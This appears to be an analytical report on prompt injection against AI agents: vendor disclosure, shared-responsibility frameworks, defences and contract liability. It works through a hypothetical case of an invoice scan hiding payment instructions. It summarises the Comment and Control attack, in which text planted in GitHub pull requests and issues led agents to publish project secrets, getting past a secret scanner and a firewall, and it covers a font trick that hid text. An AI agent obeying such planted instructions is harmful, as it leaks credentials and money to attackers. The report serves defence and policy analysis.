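In April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan published an attack on three AI agents that work inside GitHub: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent. The attack used text, not images, but it is useful for comparing how vendors disclose this kind of flaw because all three had to respond to the same problem.

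The agents read text on GitHub, such as the title of a pull request or the description of a bug. An outsider could put instructions there that made the agent publish the project's passwords and access keys on GitHub, where the attacker could collect them. Guan (2026), in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*, explains that with the Anthropic and Google tools, opening a pull request or reporting a bug could be enough to start the agent. With Copilot, somebody on the team had to assign it the task. Much like the clerk in the invoice case, that person saw only an innocent request, because GitHub's page did not display the attacker's instructions.

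The teams running the agents could partly control the risk. By default, GitHub withholds a project's secrets from pull requests that come from outside copies of the project, though some projects change this setting. Guan got past all three extra layers of protection that GitHub had put around Copilot, including a scanner for leaked passwords and a network firewall.

| Company | Response, by Guan's account | Bounty |
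|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Rated the flaw critical, at 9.4 out of 10; blocked one command and updated its documentation | $100 |
| Google | Accepted the report | $1,337 |
| GitHub (Microsoft) | Closed the report as a known issue that it could not reproduce; reopened it after Guan sent further evidence | $500 |

Guan confirms that all three companies paid bug bounties and puts Google's at $1,337. ThreatCluster, which republishes security news, gives the same figure, but The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* describes Google's payment as undisclosed. The Next Web also reports that none of the companies issued a public advisory or a CVE, so people using older versions had no warning.

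Anthropic told Guan that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", which matches the wording in its instructions. Guan writes that Anthropic updated those instructions in response to the report. A team that installed the tool before the update may never have seen the current warning, so Anthropic's argument is weaker against that team than against one that installed it later.

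Anthropic's response was also contradictory. It scored the report 9.4, which is critical on the usual severity scale, and software companies normally tell customers about flaws that serious. But when it decided what to publish, it treated the problem as a known limitation. Its technical change was narrow too, and Guan points out that an attacker could obtain the same secrets without the blocked command.

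GitHub called the problem "a previously identified architectural limitation" and said it was exploring further restrictions. This is closer to the position that some weaknesses come with the design. It may be accurate, but it doesn't explain why customers shouldn't be told about the limitation. If GitHub had already identified it, the company could have warned them before Guan's report.

### What a bug bounty covers

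A report outside a bug bounty's scope may earn nothing and lead to no fix. Comment and Control was evidently within the three companies' scope, at least in the end, because they paid for it. Their payments did not oblige them to tell anyone else, including customers who run the flawed products, because a bounty is an arrangement between the company and the researcher.

LayerX told the makers of AI assistants about an attack in which a malicious web page used a custom font to show different words on screen from those in its code. The user saw a dangerous instruction and asked the assistant whether it was safe to follow. The assistant read the code, found only harmless text and said yes. LayerX reported that every vendor it contacted except Microsoft called the problem out of scope.

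LayerX's attack is almost the reverse of an image-borne injection like the invoice case, where the agent obeys words that the clerk cannot see. Here the user follows instructions hidden from the assistant, and nobody hijacks the assistant. The vendors' refusal has some logic, since the user carries out the harmful step. But the user had asked the product for a safety check, and the product assessed different text from what was on the screen.

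An assistant that examined a screenshot would see the same words as the user and could catch LayerX's trick, but reading screenshots exposed Comet's users to attacks in faint text. To resist both attacks, a vendor has to compare the page's code with its appearance and treat any difference as suspicious.

Scope rules tend to exclude cases that depend on a user's action, such as approving an edit, trusting a folder or, as here, following an instruction. Anthropic's answer on GhostApproval and Cursor's answer to Mindgard both fit this pattern. The rules help a company decide which reports deserve money and staff time. They don't determine who should bear a loss, because a company can decline to pay a researcher for a flaw and still have sold a product that misled its customer.

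### A property to measure or a bug to number

CVEs suit prompt injection badly because they name the affected versions of a product, and every release of a model is affected. An entry for each model would stay open for as long as the model was on sale, and an entry for Fable 5.1 would look much the same as one for a model that attackers fool twenty times as often. Guan similarly argues that the injection is not a bug in the ordinary sense, because the agents have to read text from outsiders to do their job.

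In early 2026, VentureBeat argued that providers should treat resistance to injection as something testers measure under stated conditions and buyers compare. Anthropic had just published attack success rates for different kinds of agent and different numbers of attempts, with and without safeguards, and VentureBeat said security managers could now use such figures in purchasing decisions. In one test it quoted, attacks on the Claude model of the time succeeded 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts, and still 57.1% with safeguards.

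The objection to publishing the remaining risk as a percentage is that it gives customers nothing to patch. A company that checks its software against the CVE catalogue won't find a flaw that has no entry. A system card doesn't fill this gap. Anthropic's is more than 200 pages long and describes a model, but the customer may have bought a product whose maker doesn't say which model it uses. An opinion piece republished by ThreatCluster criticizes AI companies for calling a security flaw in their own products "expected behavior" and, at best, quietly changing the documentation. Its author concedes that vendors can't really fix prompt injection, but that gives them more reason to disclose the danger.

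The objection is strongest where a specific part of the product failed. In Comment and Control, the agents could access secrets they didn't need while reading text from strangers. Anthropic responded by changing the tool, so an advisory could have named the older version and the safer one. Google published such an advisory in the same month for a flaw in Gemini CLI that attackers could exploit through prompt injection. The image-resizing flaw also had a specific cause that Google could have described, even if the fix was on its own servers and customers had nothing to install.

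Measurement is better suited to Ghostcommit, in which no single component malfunctioned, and to a model's general tendency to follow text in pictures. Customers need rates for these that they can follow over time, but current system cards make that difficult. The benchmark changed between July and September. Anthropic also disclosed in September that some results in earlier cards were mislabelled, because Gray Swan had let the models use extended reasoning in tests that were supposed to exclude it. Anthropic corrected the error openly, but customers who had chosen a model based on the earlier figures would have had to find the correction in the middle of the new card.

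Providers could fix much of this without a new kind of catalogue. They could test each release against the same set of attacks as well as newer ones, report results for images separately, and notify customers when attacks succeed more often or when a different model starts answering some requests. OpenAI already keeps a dated list of changes at the top of its system card, and in September it used the list to flag corrected health scores. A fixed set of attacks would gradually become too easy, as OpenAI found with two older injection tests that it has retired, but it would still show when a model had got worse.

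Even then, the provider would send the notice to its own customers. In the invoice case, that means the software firm, or possibly only the cloud service that rents the model to the firm. The manufacturer has no account with the model provider and may not know the provider's name, so it would learn of a new danger only if the software firm passed the warning on.

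## Shared-responsibility models and what deployers can do

A shared-responsibility model is a published division of security duties between a supplier and its customers. Cursor appealed to one when it turned down Mindgard's report. The idea comes from cloud computing. A company with its own data centre has to secure everything in it, but as Microsoft explains, some of those duties move to the provider when the company rents from a cloud. The usual formula is that the provider handles security "of the cloud" and the customer handles security "in the cloud". Amazon's cloud business, AWS, uses this formula in *Security, Guardrails, and Observability in Amazon Bedrock*. Bedrock is its service for renting AI models.

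How many duties move depends on what the customer rents:

- With infrastructure as a service, the customer rents computers and runs its own model and software on them.
- With a platform as a service, the provider runs the model and the customer builds an application around it.
- With software as a service, the provider runs the finished application.

In the invoice case, the software firm rents a platform and the manufacturer buys finished software.

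The division works well for ordinary cloud security because each side secures what it controls. The provider guards the building and maintains the machines, and the customer decides who gets a password. Responsibility for prompt injection is harder to divide because the weakness is in the provider's model, while the image and the permission to make payments come from the customer's side.

### Who is supposed to stop an injection

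AWS states in *Prompt injection security*, its guidance for Bedrock, that preventing prompt injection "lies with the customer". It compares this to its database services, where it supplies a secure database and customers must prevent SQL injection in their own code. David C warned against this comparison because Bedrock customers have no equivalent of parameterised queries for prompts.

AWS tells customers to use parameterised queries and remove special characters from input. This may protect a database behind the agent, but it won't neutralise an instruction written as a plain sentence in a scan. Other parts of its advice are more useful, such as limiting the application's privileges and using a model to check whether a user's input is safe. AWS assigns no duty to the model provider, though it tells customers to read the provider's documentation.

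Microsoft divides an AI product into a platform, an application and the way people use it, and generally makes whoever performs a task responsible for securing it. The platform needs a filter for harmful instructions. The application needs a second safety system to inspect the material the application adds to the prompt and its exchanges with plugins and data sources. Microsoft doesn't mention prompt injection when it describes these duties, but a scanned invoice with hidden instructions would enter through the application, so the second system should cover it.

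Google's Secure AI Framework divides the work between "model creators", who train models, and "model consumers", who build products with them. Google's *SAIF Risk Map* calls prompt injection "an inherent risk in AI models". Google's *Controls* assigns input filtering and training against attacks to both groups, but permissions, user approval and logging to consumers alone. Google's *Focus on Agents* also lists only consumers as able to mitigate rogue actions, including those caused by an injection.

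Google's *SAIF Map* defines the two groups, and by its definitions the software firm in the invoice case is a consumer. The manufacturer doesn't clearly belong to either group because it neither trains a model nor builds a product. Google belongs to both when it sells a tool such as Gemini CLI, so under its own framework Google was responsible for making sure that Gemini CLI asked before emailing someone's calendar.

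The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, puts more of the work on suppliers. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes the alliance's catalogue of 247 controls, with separate guidelines for cloud providers, model providers, application providers, customers and companies that run AI platforms. Suppliers must filter inputs and help the model distinguish instructions from data. Under the alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)*, customers mainly check that suppliers have done so. All parties must set security boundaries for agents.

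The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), whose contributors and reviewers include staff of Google, Amazon, Anthropic and Meta, published a framework in May 2026. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) works through an injection that makes a customer-service chatbot reveal personal data:

- The model provider answers for the model's susceptibility and for documenting known weaknesses.
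- The cloud provider answers for keeping customers' systems separate, which limits how far the damage spreads.
- The application developer answers for filtering inputs and controlling which data the chatbot can reach.
- The deployer answers for classifying its data, deciding what the chatbot may access and having a plan for incidents.

CoSAI wants companies to ask which controls failed in an incident and who must repair each one, rather than whose fault it was. This suits prompt injection better than AWS's answer because several controls usually fail together.

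### How the split changes with the product

Microsoft's division of responsibility varies most clearly with the type of service. A customer that brings its own model manages the security of the model, data and application. On Microsoft's Azure AI platform, Microsoft and the customer share this work. For finished products such as Copilot, Microsoft accepts operational responsibility for the whole application, including its plugins and safety systems. The customer still manages its data and its employees' access.

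Microsoft advises organisations to start with finished products because these leave them with the least to secure. Microsoft sells those products, but the advice is reasonable for a company without AI specialists. However, a vendor responsible for running a product may not fix problems quickly. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, first closed the Comment and Control report about its Copilot agent as a known issue.

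AWS's guidance covers only Bedrock, and CoSAI noted in May that AWS had published no shared-responsibility model specifically for AI. Google and the Cloud Security Alliance assign duties by role instead of by type of service, so a deployer takes on more duties if it starts running an open model itself.

CoSAI also assigns responsibility for the different kinds of material that go into a prompt:

| Material | Rented infrastructure | Rented platform | Finished product |
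|---|---|---|---|
| User's input | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Retrieved documents | Customer | Shared | Application developer |
| Prompts for using tools | Customer | Provider of the agent platform | Application developer |
| Built-in safety instructions | Model provider | Model provider | Model provider |

This produces an odd result in the invoice case. The clerk passed on the scan, so it probably counts as user input, which is the manufacturer's responsibility. If the agent had collected the same scan from a mailbox, the scan would look more like a retrieved document, which is the software firm's responsibility. Yet the clerk could not have seen the faint text in either case.

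CoSAI's division of responsibility also depends on how independently the agent works. When a person starts each action, the user or deployer is mainly accountable. When a person approves the agent's plans or supervises it closely, accountability for the agent's behaviour shifts to the application developer. When people handle only exceptions, as with the manufacturer's agent, the developer shares accountability with the provider of the agent platform, and the deployer must still set the limits. The manufacturer's decision not to require approval increases the suppliers' duties under this framework, although the suppliers may have had no say in it.

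### What the frameworks leave out

None of the five organisations assigns responsibility for image-borne injection separately from other prompt injection. AWS and CoSAI don't discuss it, and Microsoft mentions images only as one type of content that connected systems may handle. Google comes closest. In its paper on secure agents, it notes that an agent's input can include images and audio, and that telling trusted commands from untrusted data is a critical challenge. The Cloud Security Alliance wants suppliers to validate input from every source, which would include images, but its examples of how to mark input are all text.

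The frameworks don't bind anyone by themselves. CoSAI states that its document sets no consequences for failure and leaves liability to law, contracts and company policy. A supplier can assess itself against the Cloud Security Alliance's matrix or pay for an outside audit, but both are voluntary. A customer that wants to enforce one of these divisions of responsibility has to put it in a contract.

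### Can each party do what it is told?

AWS asks its customers to prevent prompt injection, which they cannot do. A software firm can filter scans and limit what its agent may do, but it can't guarantee that a rented model will ignore hidden instructions. A duty to limit the harm from prompt injection would be realistic.

Google's list similarly includes model consumers among those who can train a model to resist attacks, but a firm that rents a closed model can usually do little more than test it. Google also names only consumers as able to mitigate rogue actions. But attack success rates varied widely between models in tests by Chen and colleagues, so the companies that train models clearly affect how often an agent goes wrong. Google is right about what happens once a model has been fooled, because only controls around the model can then block the action.

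The Cloud Security Alliance wants models to "clearly distinguish" instructions from data, which no supplier can yet guarantee. It suggests that model providers put markers around different parts of the input. A provider can mark a whole scanned invoice as data, but it can't put a marker between the genuine lines and the attacker's line, because both are in the same picture. Marking the whole scan may still help, since warnings around extracted text reduced attacks in tests by Chen and colleagues.

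AI customers can do most of what the Cloud Security Alliance asks of them, but they may not learn much from it. The manufacturer could request test results from the software firm, which would have to ask the model provider, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reported a separate rate for image attacks in September. The Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* also warns against relying only on suppliers' audits. The manufacturer could therefore have a tester submit invoices with harmless hidden instructions.

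Microsoft's promise for finished products is easier to keep, since it can change both the application and the safety systems around the model. Most of CoSAI's assignments are also realistic. A model provider can document weaknesses, a developer can restrict access, and a deployer can decide which data an agent needs. CoSAI is less successful at its aim of giving each component exactly one accountable party, because it marks many duties as shared, and companies that share a duty can still blame each other after a loss.

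The next table applies the five frameworks to the invoice case. The software firm ("the firm") rents its model through AWS in the first column and through Microsoft in the second. The entries involve some interpretation because the frameworks were not written for this exact chain of companies.

| Control | AWS | Microsoft | Google | Cloud Security Alliance | CoSAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the model more resistant | No duty for the model provider | Microsoft and the firm | Model provider and the firm | Model provider; manufacturer checks | Model provider |
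| Limit payment rights | The firm | The firm for plugins; manufacturer for access | The firm | Everyone | The firm builds limits; manufacturer sets them |
| Separate scans from private data and outgoing channels | The firm | The firm | The firm | Everyone | The firm; manufacturer classifies data |
| Require a person's approval | Not mentioned | Manufacturer, as part of overseeing use | The firm | No specific application-security control | The firm builds it; manufacturer sets the policy |
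| Scan the image | The firm | Microsoft and the firm | Model provider and the firm | All suppliers; manufacturer checks | The firm |
| Keep logs | Not mentioned | Manufacturer, as part of monitoring use | The firm | Everyone | The firm keeps them; manufacturer decides for how long |
| Refuse images | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The frameworks agree that the software firm has to limit what its agent can do, but they disagree about the manufacturer. AWS and Google hardly mention companies in the manufacturer's position, even though the manufacturer chose to let the agent pay without approval.

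### Limiting what the agent can reach

Restricting the agent's permissions is the deployer's best protection. Google recommends giving an agent as few tools and rights as the task allows and adjusting them to each request. In the invoice case, an ordinary program outside the model should block payments to accounts not already on file. The agent also must not be able to edit the supplier file, or the attacker could have it add the account first.

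Under this rule, the agent could still overpay a genuine supplier, but the manufacturer would have a better chance of recovering that money. The main drawback is that staff would have to spend time checking suppliers that change banks.

The evidence for strict permissions is good, although little of it comes from experiments with images. A model cannot use a tool that it doesn't have, so this protection doesn't depend on how often attacks succeed. The University of Washington researchers found that AI browsers with fewer permissions were generally safer. But these limits can fail. Gemini CLI once didn't enforce its users' lists of permitted commands, and an outsider expanded what Grok could do with a cryptocurrency wallet. The deployer therefore needs the vendor to build the limit properly, unless it can set the same limit somewhere else. For example, if the manufacturer's bank allows payments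 to be restricted to approved accounts, the manufacturer can do so without the software firm's help.

Separation mainly protects against data theft. To steal data with an image, an attacker needs an agent that can read the image, access private data and send that data out. Removing any one of these abilities prevents the theft. Outgoing channels are easy to miss, and Google lists several, including shared documents, emails, and web addresses or image links that contain the stolen data. Blocking email alone would not have protected Comet's users from the screenshot attack.

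A vendor can also separate reading a picture from acting on it. One model reads the invoice without access to any tools and returns only fixed fields, such as the supplier's number and the amount. An ordinary program then checks those fields and looks up the supplier's bank account. Text in the scan can still corrupt a field, but it can't make the reading model send an email or open a customer file.

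This design costs more to build and makes the agent less flexible, since the model that reads an unusual invoice can't search old correspondence for an explanation. The reasoning behind the design is sound, but Chen and colleagues did not test it, so it has no comparable attack success rate. It also needs the vendor's cooperation, because a manufacturer that buys a finished agent can refuse to connect it to the company mailbox but can't split it in two.

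### Asking a person

Google wants user approval for any action that changes a user's data or that an agent takes on the user's behalf. For a payment agent, that means every payment. At 300 invoices a month and two minutes per approval, the manufacturer would spend ten hours a month on approvals. People who approve hundreds of correct payments are also likely to stop checking them carefully.

Selective approval takes less staff time and is probably more effective. If ten of the 300 invoices give new bank details and an employee spends 15 minutes confirming each by telephone, the calls take two and a half hours a month. The employee has to call a number already on file, because the attacker may have put a false one on the invoice.

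The approval screen matters as much as the rule. In the invoice case, looking at the scan again would probably not have helped. The person approving the payment needs to see the destination account and a warning that it is new. The software should take this information from the payment instruction itself, because a hijacked model could write a misleading summary.

Approval can stop a payment if the person recognises that it is wrong, but the disclosed attacks show how it can fail. The Gemini CLI attack used a configuration that skipped confirmations, and in GhostApproval the approval box named the wrong file. Neither case shows how often a careful person would catch an attack when the approval screen is accurate. OpenAI's confirmation policy reduced unauthorised transactions in its workplace tests by only about a third, which suggests that a fixed rule is safer than letting the model decide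 when to ask.

CoSAI makes developers responsible for building ways for people to intervene, and deployers responsible for training staff and deciding when to intervene. For agents as independent as the manufacturer's, it also calls for testing the shutdown switch monthly or after each new deployment. Shutting an agent down after a theft can prevent another one, but it can't recover a payment already sent.

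### Scanning images or refusing them

Image scanning can stop an attack before the main model reads it. It has better experimental evidence than most other measures, though the results are mixed. In tests by Chen and colleagues, blurring images worked much better on GPT-5.5 than on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Perplexity's BrowseSafe++ caught about 93% of attacks and wrongly flagged 6% of clean pages. Ghostcommit's detector did well in a smaller test on code.

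If a detector had the BrowseSafe++ rates on invoices, the manufacturer would get about 18 false alarms a month from 300 honest ones, which an accounts department could manage. The attacks it missed would be a bigger problem. If an attacker sent ten different malicious scans and the detector's results were independent, the chance that at least one got through would be:

1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 52%

A theft would also require the model to follow the instructions in that scan, which the calculation doesn't account for. The calculation also uses rates for web pages, and invoices may be easier or harder to check. Still, it shows that a deployer shouldn't rely on scanning alone when an attacker can easily keep trying.

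Scanning needs more cooperation from the provider than a deployer may expect, because only the provider can supply an image that its servers have shrunk. A deployer should test the scanner with both images and typed injections.

Refusing images removes this route completely, but if the manufacturer sent typed invoices to the same agent instead, an attacker could put the instructions in the text. The manufacturer could remove that risk too by requiring suppliers to send invoices as structured data, with the amount and account number in fixed fields that ordinary software can read without a language model.

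The protection follows from the design, so it needs little experimental support. It burdens suppliers that can't produce structured invoices, including some the manufacturer may not want to lose. The manufacturer could have employees enter those suppliers' scanned invoices by hand, but it would then lose part of the savings that justified the agent. The vendor also has to confirm that the product doesn't convert other files to images before the model reads them, because if it does, the model will still receive images even when the deployer blocks image files.

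### Keeping a record

Logs can help a company notice an attack, stop it from happening again and show who could have prevented it, though they don't prevent the first loss. Google wants an agent's actions, tool use and reasoning to be auditable. CoSAI has a more specific list of what to log, including the agent's identity, the details of every tool call, and each time a person overrides the agent. Recording the agent's identity matters most when the agent works under an employee's login, as Comet's assistant does.

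CoSAI's list doesn't separately mention the image the agent read. In the invoice case, the tool calls would show where the money went but not why the agent sent it there. The manufacturer needs the original scan and needs the software firm to record the version it sent to the model. It may also need the model provider to say which model answered, since Anthropic sometimes passes a blocked request to an older model.

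Keeping all of this takes up storage and creates a privacy risk because invoices and model logs can contain personal information. CoSAI makes the deployer responsible for deciding how long to keep agent logs and expects the platform to offer suitable settings. AWS divides incident response similarly. *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock* makes AWS responsible for incidents in Bedrock itself and leaves the customer to handle its own side, which will be difficult if the customer hasn't kept records.

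The case for logging is practical, since a company that can't reconstruct what happened will struggle to fix the cause or recover money from a supplier. No study cited here measures how much logging reduces losses.

### Should the deployer carry the duty?

The argument for making the deployer responsible is that it decides which documents the agent reads and what the agent may do with them, and it gets the savings from automation. The deployer also knows its business best. A model provider can't tell whether a $400,000 payment is normal for a particular supplier, but the manufacturer deploying the agent can. Barking Iguana, a software engineer's website, makes a similar argument about customers of managed AI services: "Ownership is a statement about which decisions are yours."

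Under that principle, responsibility doesn't always fall on the deployer. In the invoice case, the software firm chose the model, wrote the agent's instructions and decided which safeguards to include. The manufacturer chose only among the settings the firm gave it. If those settings didn't include a limit on new accounts, the manufacturer could only require approval for every payment, find a limit elsewhere or not use the agent.

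The main counterargument is that a deployer can't inspect or retrain the model. It can't see why an attack works in one scan but not another, and it may not notice when the supplier changes models. Even the software firm depends on the provider for basic facts. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* asks builders whether their model has built-in protection against prompt injection. A firm renting a closed model can answer only from the provider's information and its own tests.

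Keeping some of the duty with the provider also has practical advantages. When a provider makes its model more resistant, every customer benefits, whereas thousands of deployers would each have to pay for their own scanner. If deployers carried the whole duty, providers would have less reason to invest in making their models resistant.

The two arguments mostly concern different duties. The deployer has the better claim to decide what an agent may do, and it should be responsible for that decision if it had a workable way to limit the agent and knew why the limit mattered. The provider should be responsible for how well the model resists prompt injection and for telling customers about its weaknesses. The vendor connects the two, so it should build the limits, turn them on by default and pass the provider's warnings on to deployers.

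In the invoice case, the manufacturer would bear most of the responsibility if the firm had supplied a rule against paying new accounts and the manufacturer had knowingly switched it off. The manufacturer would bear much less if the firm had sold the agent as safe to run without approval and offered no such rule.

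## Contracts and insurance: who bears the loss between businesses

In the invoice case, the manufacturer has a contract with the software firm, and the firm has one with the model provider or the cloud service. The manufacturer has no contract with the provider, so it would normally claim its $400,000 from the firm. The firm could then try to recover what it paid from the provider or the cloud service.

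Standard business terms leave the customer little to recover from the supplier. The supplier usually disclaims warranties (promises about how well the product works) and makes the customer responsible for what the AI produces. If the customer still has a claim, a liability cap limits how much it can recover.

### The clause that makes customers "solely responsible"

In November 2026, the law firm Dickinson Wright warned in *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* that one of the biggest builders of AI agents had updated its Commercial Terms to make business customers "solely responsible" when its AI makes a mistake.

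The description fits Meta. National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* quotes a clause from the version that took effect on 30 October 2026. The clause says that AI features may make mistakes and that customers are "solely responsible for and assume any and all risks" of those features and the resulting content. Anthropic and OpenAI fit less well, because Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* have a similar name but don't contain the phrase, and OpenAI's business terms have contained it for years.

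Meta's terms govern any commercial use of its products, including advertising, Facebook pages and WhatsApp Business accounts. They replaced a version dated 6 March 2024, according to Search Engine Journal's *Meta's New Terms Expand Crawling Rights Beyond Advertisers*. A business accepts the terms by continuing to use the products. If it disagrees, it has to stop using them, which is unrealistic for most organisations, according to National Law Review.

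Separate terms for Meta's Business Agents, which answer customers' questions, add an indemnity that requires the business to cover claims against Meta arising from its use of the agent. If an agent on WhatsApp misstates a refund policy, the business may face a claim from its customer and also owe Meta's legal costs. The phrase "any and all risks" leaves little room for an exception if the agent can read pictures and hidden text in one caused the misstatement.

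Dickinson Wright contrasts the clause with a bill in Congress, the AI Agent Accountability Act, that would make companies that build or run agents liable for some of the harm the agents do. Other companies divided responsibility this way before Meta did. OpenAI's *Business Terms* (2023) made customers "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs". ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, lists a similar OpenAI clause in *User Solely Responsible For App Actions* and classes it as common, with the type present on 282 of the 352 platforms it follows. Meta's update is notable mainly because it applies to every business with a page or an advertising account, most of which have no lawyer reading the terms and no chance to negotiate.

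### Who answers for what an agent does

The technology site Reworked reports that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic all disclaim warranties about the accuracy of outputs, exclude consequential losses and typically cap damages at the previous 12 months' fees. Microsoft also makes users responsible for how they use the outputs of Copilot, its AI assistant. In its shared-responsibility model, Microsoft accepts responsibility for running Copilot's safety systems, but this doesn't oblige it to pay when they fail.

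| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 17 June 2025, unchanged in October 2026 | Copy from June 2025 | 30 October 2026 |
| Outputs | Customer must evaluate them and decide where human review is appropriate | Customer is "solely responsible" for their use and evaluation | Customer is "solely responsible" for the AI features' risks and content |
| Performance warranty | None; supplied "as is" | Limited: services must match their documentation in all material respects; otherwise "as is" | None; supplied "as is" |
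| Indirect losses | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded in the Business Agent terms |

The dates for Anthropic come from ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, and the OpenAI wording comes from OpenAI's *Services Agreement*. OpenAI has since issued a version dated 1 January 2026. The date on a contract can also be misleading, because suppliers incorporate other documents that they update separately. For example, Anthropic's terms incorporate its *Usage Policy* (2026), whose current version includes guidelines for agents and took effect on 12 November.

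Clauses about outputs make most sense for a chatbot, because a person reads the answer and decides what to do with it. An agent's output may be a command to a bank, which takes effect immediately. Anthropic requires customers to evaluate outputs "before using or sharing" them, but lets customers decide whether that calls for human review. If the software firm in the invoice case rents a Claude model, it is Anthropic's customer and would have to explain why it sold an agent that could pay $400,000 without anyone checking the payment.

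The main text of Anthropic's business terms doesn't separately mention actions by agents, but it makes the customer responsible for "all activity under its account". Its consumer terms are more explicit, making users responsible for "all Actions" as well as everything they submit. According to ConductAtlas's summary of OpenAI's change of 30 September 2026, people who deploy Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, must give them clear instructions, set appropriate limits and monitor what they do, and are liable for the agents' transactions.

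Someone who carries out another person's instructions often owes that person duties of loyalty and care. Loyal Agents, a project that proposes such duties for AI agents, notes that OpenAI's business agreement contains an express no-agency clause. The clause should help OpenAI argue that it didn't owe those duties when its model made a payment for a customer.

OpenAI also disclaims responsibility for customer content and third-party content, according to ConductAtlas. A malicious scan is arguably both, since the customer submitted it and a third party wrote the instructions hidden in it.

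Application vendors use similar terms. PromptArmor's *How Vendors Deflect Liability for AI Risk* describes the terms of Splunk, which makes software for monitoring computer systems. Splunk's customers are primarily responsible for reviewing and approving actions by its AI agents. They also appear to have to indemnify Splunk against claims that arise because they didn't apply the required oversight. Splunk appears to remain liable for defects in its AI features, for its own gross negligence or misconduct, and for breaking its explicit obligations. PromptArmor sells security services, and it presents its reading of the terms as tentative.

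If the software firm in the invoice case used terms like Splunk's, the manufacturer would have a much weaker claim because it switched off human approval. The manufacturer could still argue that an agent is defective if it follows instructions in a supplier's scan. The firm would reply that every such model has this weakness and that human approval was the agreed protection against it.

### Caps, exclusions and indemnities

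Anthropic limits each party's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The limit covers claims for negligence and product liability as well as breach of contract, and it applies even if the loss was foreseeable. Anthropic also excludes consequential and indirect losses, including lost profits and lost data.

Lawyers could argue about whether stolen money is a direct or a consequential loss. The manufacturer would call it direct, because making a payment was the agent's job and the payment went to the wrong account. The supplier would answer that the loss resulted from a thief's decision and from permissions the customer had granted. Anthropic's terms don't list stolen funds among their examples of excluded losses, which helps the customer, but the list isn't exhaustive.

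Negotiated software contracts often set a higher liability cap for data breaches, but Anthropic's standard terms do not. Anthropic promises to protect confidential information, which includes everything the customer submits, with at least reasonable care, but the ordinary cap applies if it fails. A customer might not be able to show a breach of that promise, because in attacks like the calendar theft through Gemini CLI, the data leaves through a tool that the customer connected, and the supplier's servers may have worked as intended.

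A provider's indemnity would rarely help the victim of an injection. Anthropic's covers only claims by third parties that the customer's use of the service, or its outputs, infringed their intellectual property. It would not cover the manufacturer's loss, because the manufacturer suffered that loss itself and it does not involve copyright or patents.

The customer's indemnity to Anthropic is broader, covering third-party claims related to anything the customer or its users submitted, and claims about use that breaks the usage policy. Suppose a malicious scan makes the software firm's agent publish a supplier's bank details, and the supplier sues Anthropic. The claim arguably relates to the scan, which the firm submitted, so the firm might have to pay for Anthropic's defence and any judgment. Anthropic's cap doesn't apply to indemnities, so the firm could owe an unlimited amount over an image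 that neither company created. Its own claim against Anthropic would be limited to a year's fees. The firm would have a defence to the extent that the supplier's claim arose from Anthropic's own violation of law or breach of contract.

Customers get even less protection for products still in testing. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability for beta services to $1,000 or the previous 12 months' fees, whichever is lower. OpenAI accepts no liability for its beta services, according to ConductAtlas. Suppliers often release new agent features as previews, so these weaker terms can apply to the products that have been tested least.

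### The invoice loss in figures

Suppose the manufacturer paid the software firm $60,000 over the past year, and their contract caps the firm's liability at 12 months' fees. If the manufacturer proves that the firm is liable for the whole loss, it can recover:

min(proven loss, cap) = min($400,000, $60,000) = $60,000

That is 15% of the loss, and the manufacturer bears the other $340,000. If the firm has validly disclaimed responsibility for the agent's actions, the manufacturer recovers nothing. The result is sensitive to terms that a buyer may barely notice:

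| Contract between the manufacturer and the firm | Most it could recover | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Firm disclaims responsibility for the agent's actions | $0 | 0% |
| Agent is a beta product with a $1,000 limit | $1,000 | 0.25% |
| Cap of 12 months' fees, but only two months paid so far | $10,000 | 2.5% |
| Cap of 12 months' fees | $60,000 | 15% |
| Negotiated cap of five times the annual fees | $300,000 | 75% |
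| No cap, or a proven exception to it | $400,000 | 100% |

The cap would have to be almost seven times the annual fees to cover the whole loss. The fees reflect the price of the software, but the possible loss depends on how much money the agent can move. The possible loss is therefore largest relative to the fees when a cheap agent has access to its owner's large bank account.

A small claim may not be worth pursuing. If the manufacturer would spend an unrecoverable $30,000 on arbitration for an even chance of winning $60,000, its expected gain is zero. Under Anthropic's terms, a single arbitrator decides disputes, in Dublin for European customers and in San Francisco for the rest. Arbitration is usually private, so other customers learn little from the result.

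The firm is also at risk, because one malicious image can work against many businesses that use the same product. If it worked against ten customers with the same contract and similar losses, the firm could owe them $600,000 in total. If the firm had paid the model provider $150,000 that year, and the provider's cap covers all ten claims together, as Anthropic's appears to, the firm could recover at most a quarter of what it owed. A small firm might go bankrupt before paying, and the manufacturer might then not receive even its $60,000.

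The cloud service adds another contract. Under Anthropic's terms for customers who reach its models through Amazon's or Google's cloud, Anthropic isn't responsible for those platforms. The customer would then have to show whether the model or the platform had failed, and the evidence might be on servers the customer can't inspect. For safety reviews, Anthropic may keep what customers submit to some models, so a copy of the image could exist, but the terms don't oblige Anthropic to give a customer that copy for a lawsuit.

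### What a disclosed weakness does to a warranty claim

A warranty claim depends on whether the model fell short of what the provider promised. If the provider sold the model "as is" and had published tests in which the model sometimes followed planted instructions, a successful injection doesn't contradict any promise. OpenAI's warranty that its services match their documentation adds little unless the documentation promises that the model resists such instructions. The published tests also make it harder for a software firm to argue that it relied on the model being safe.

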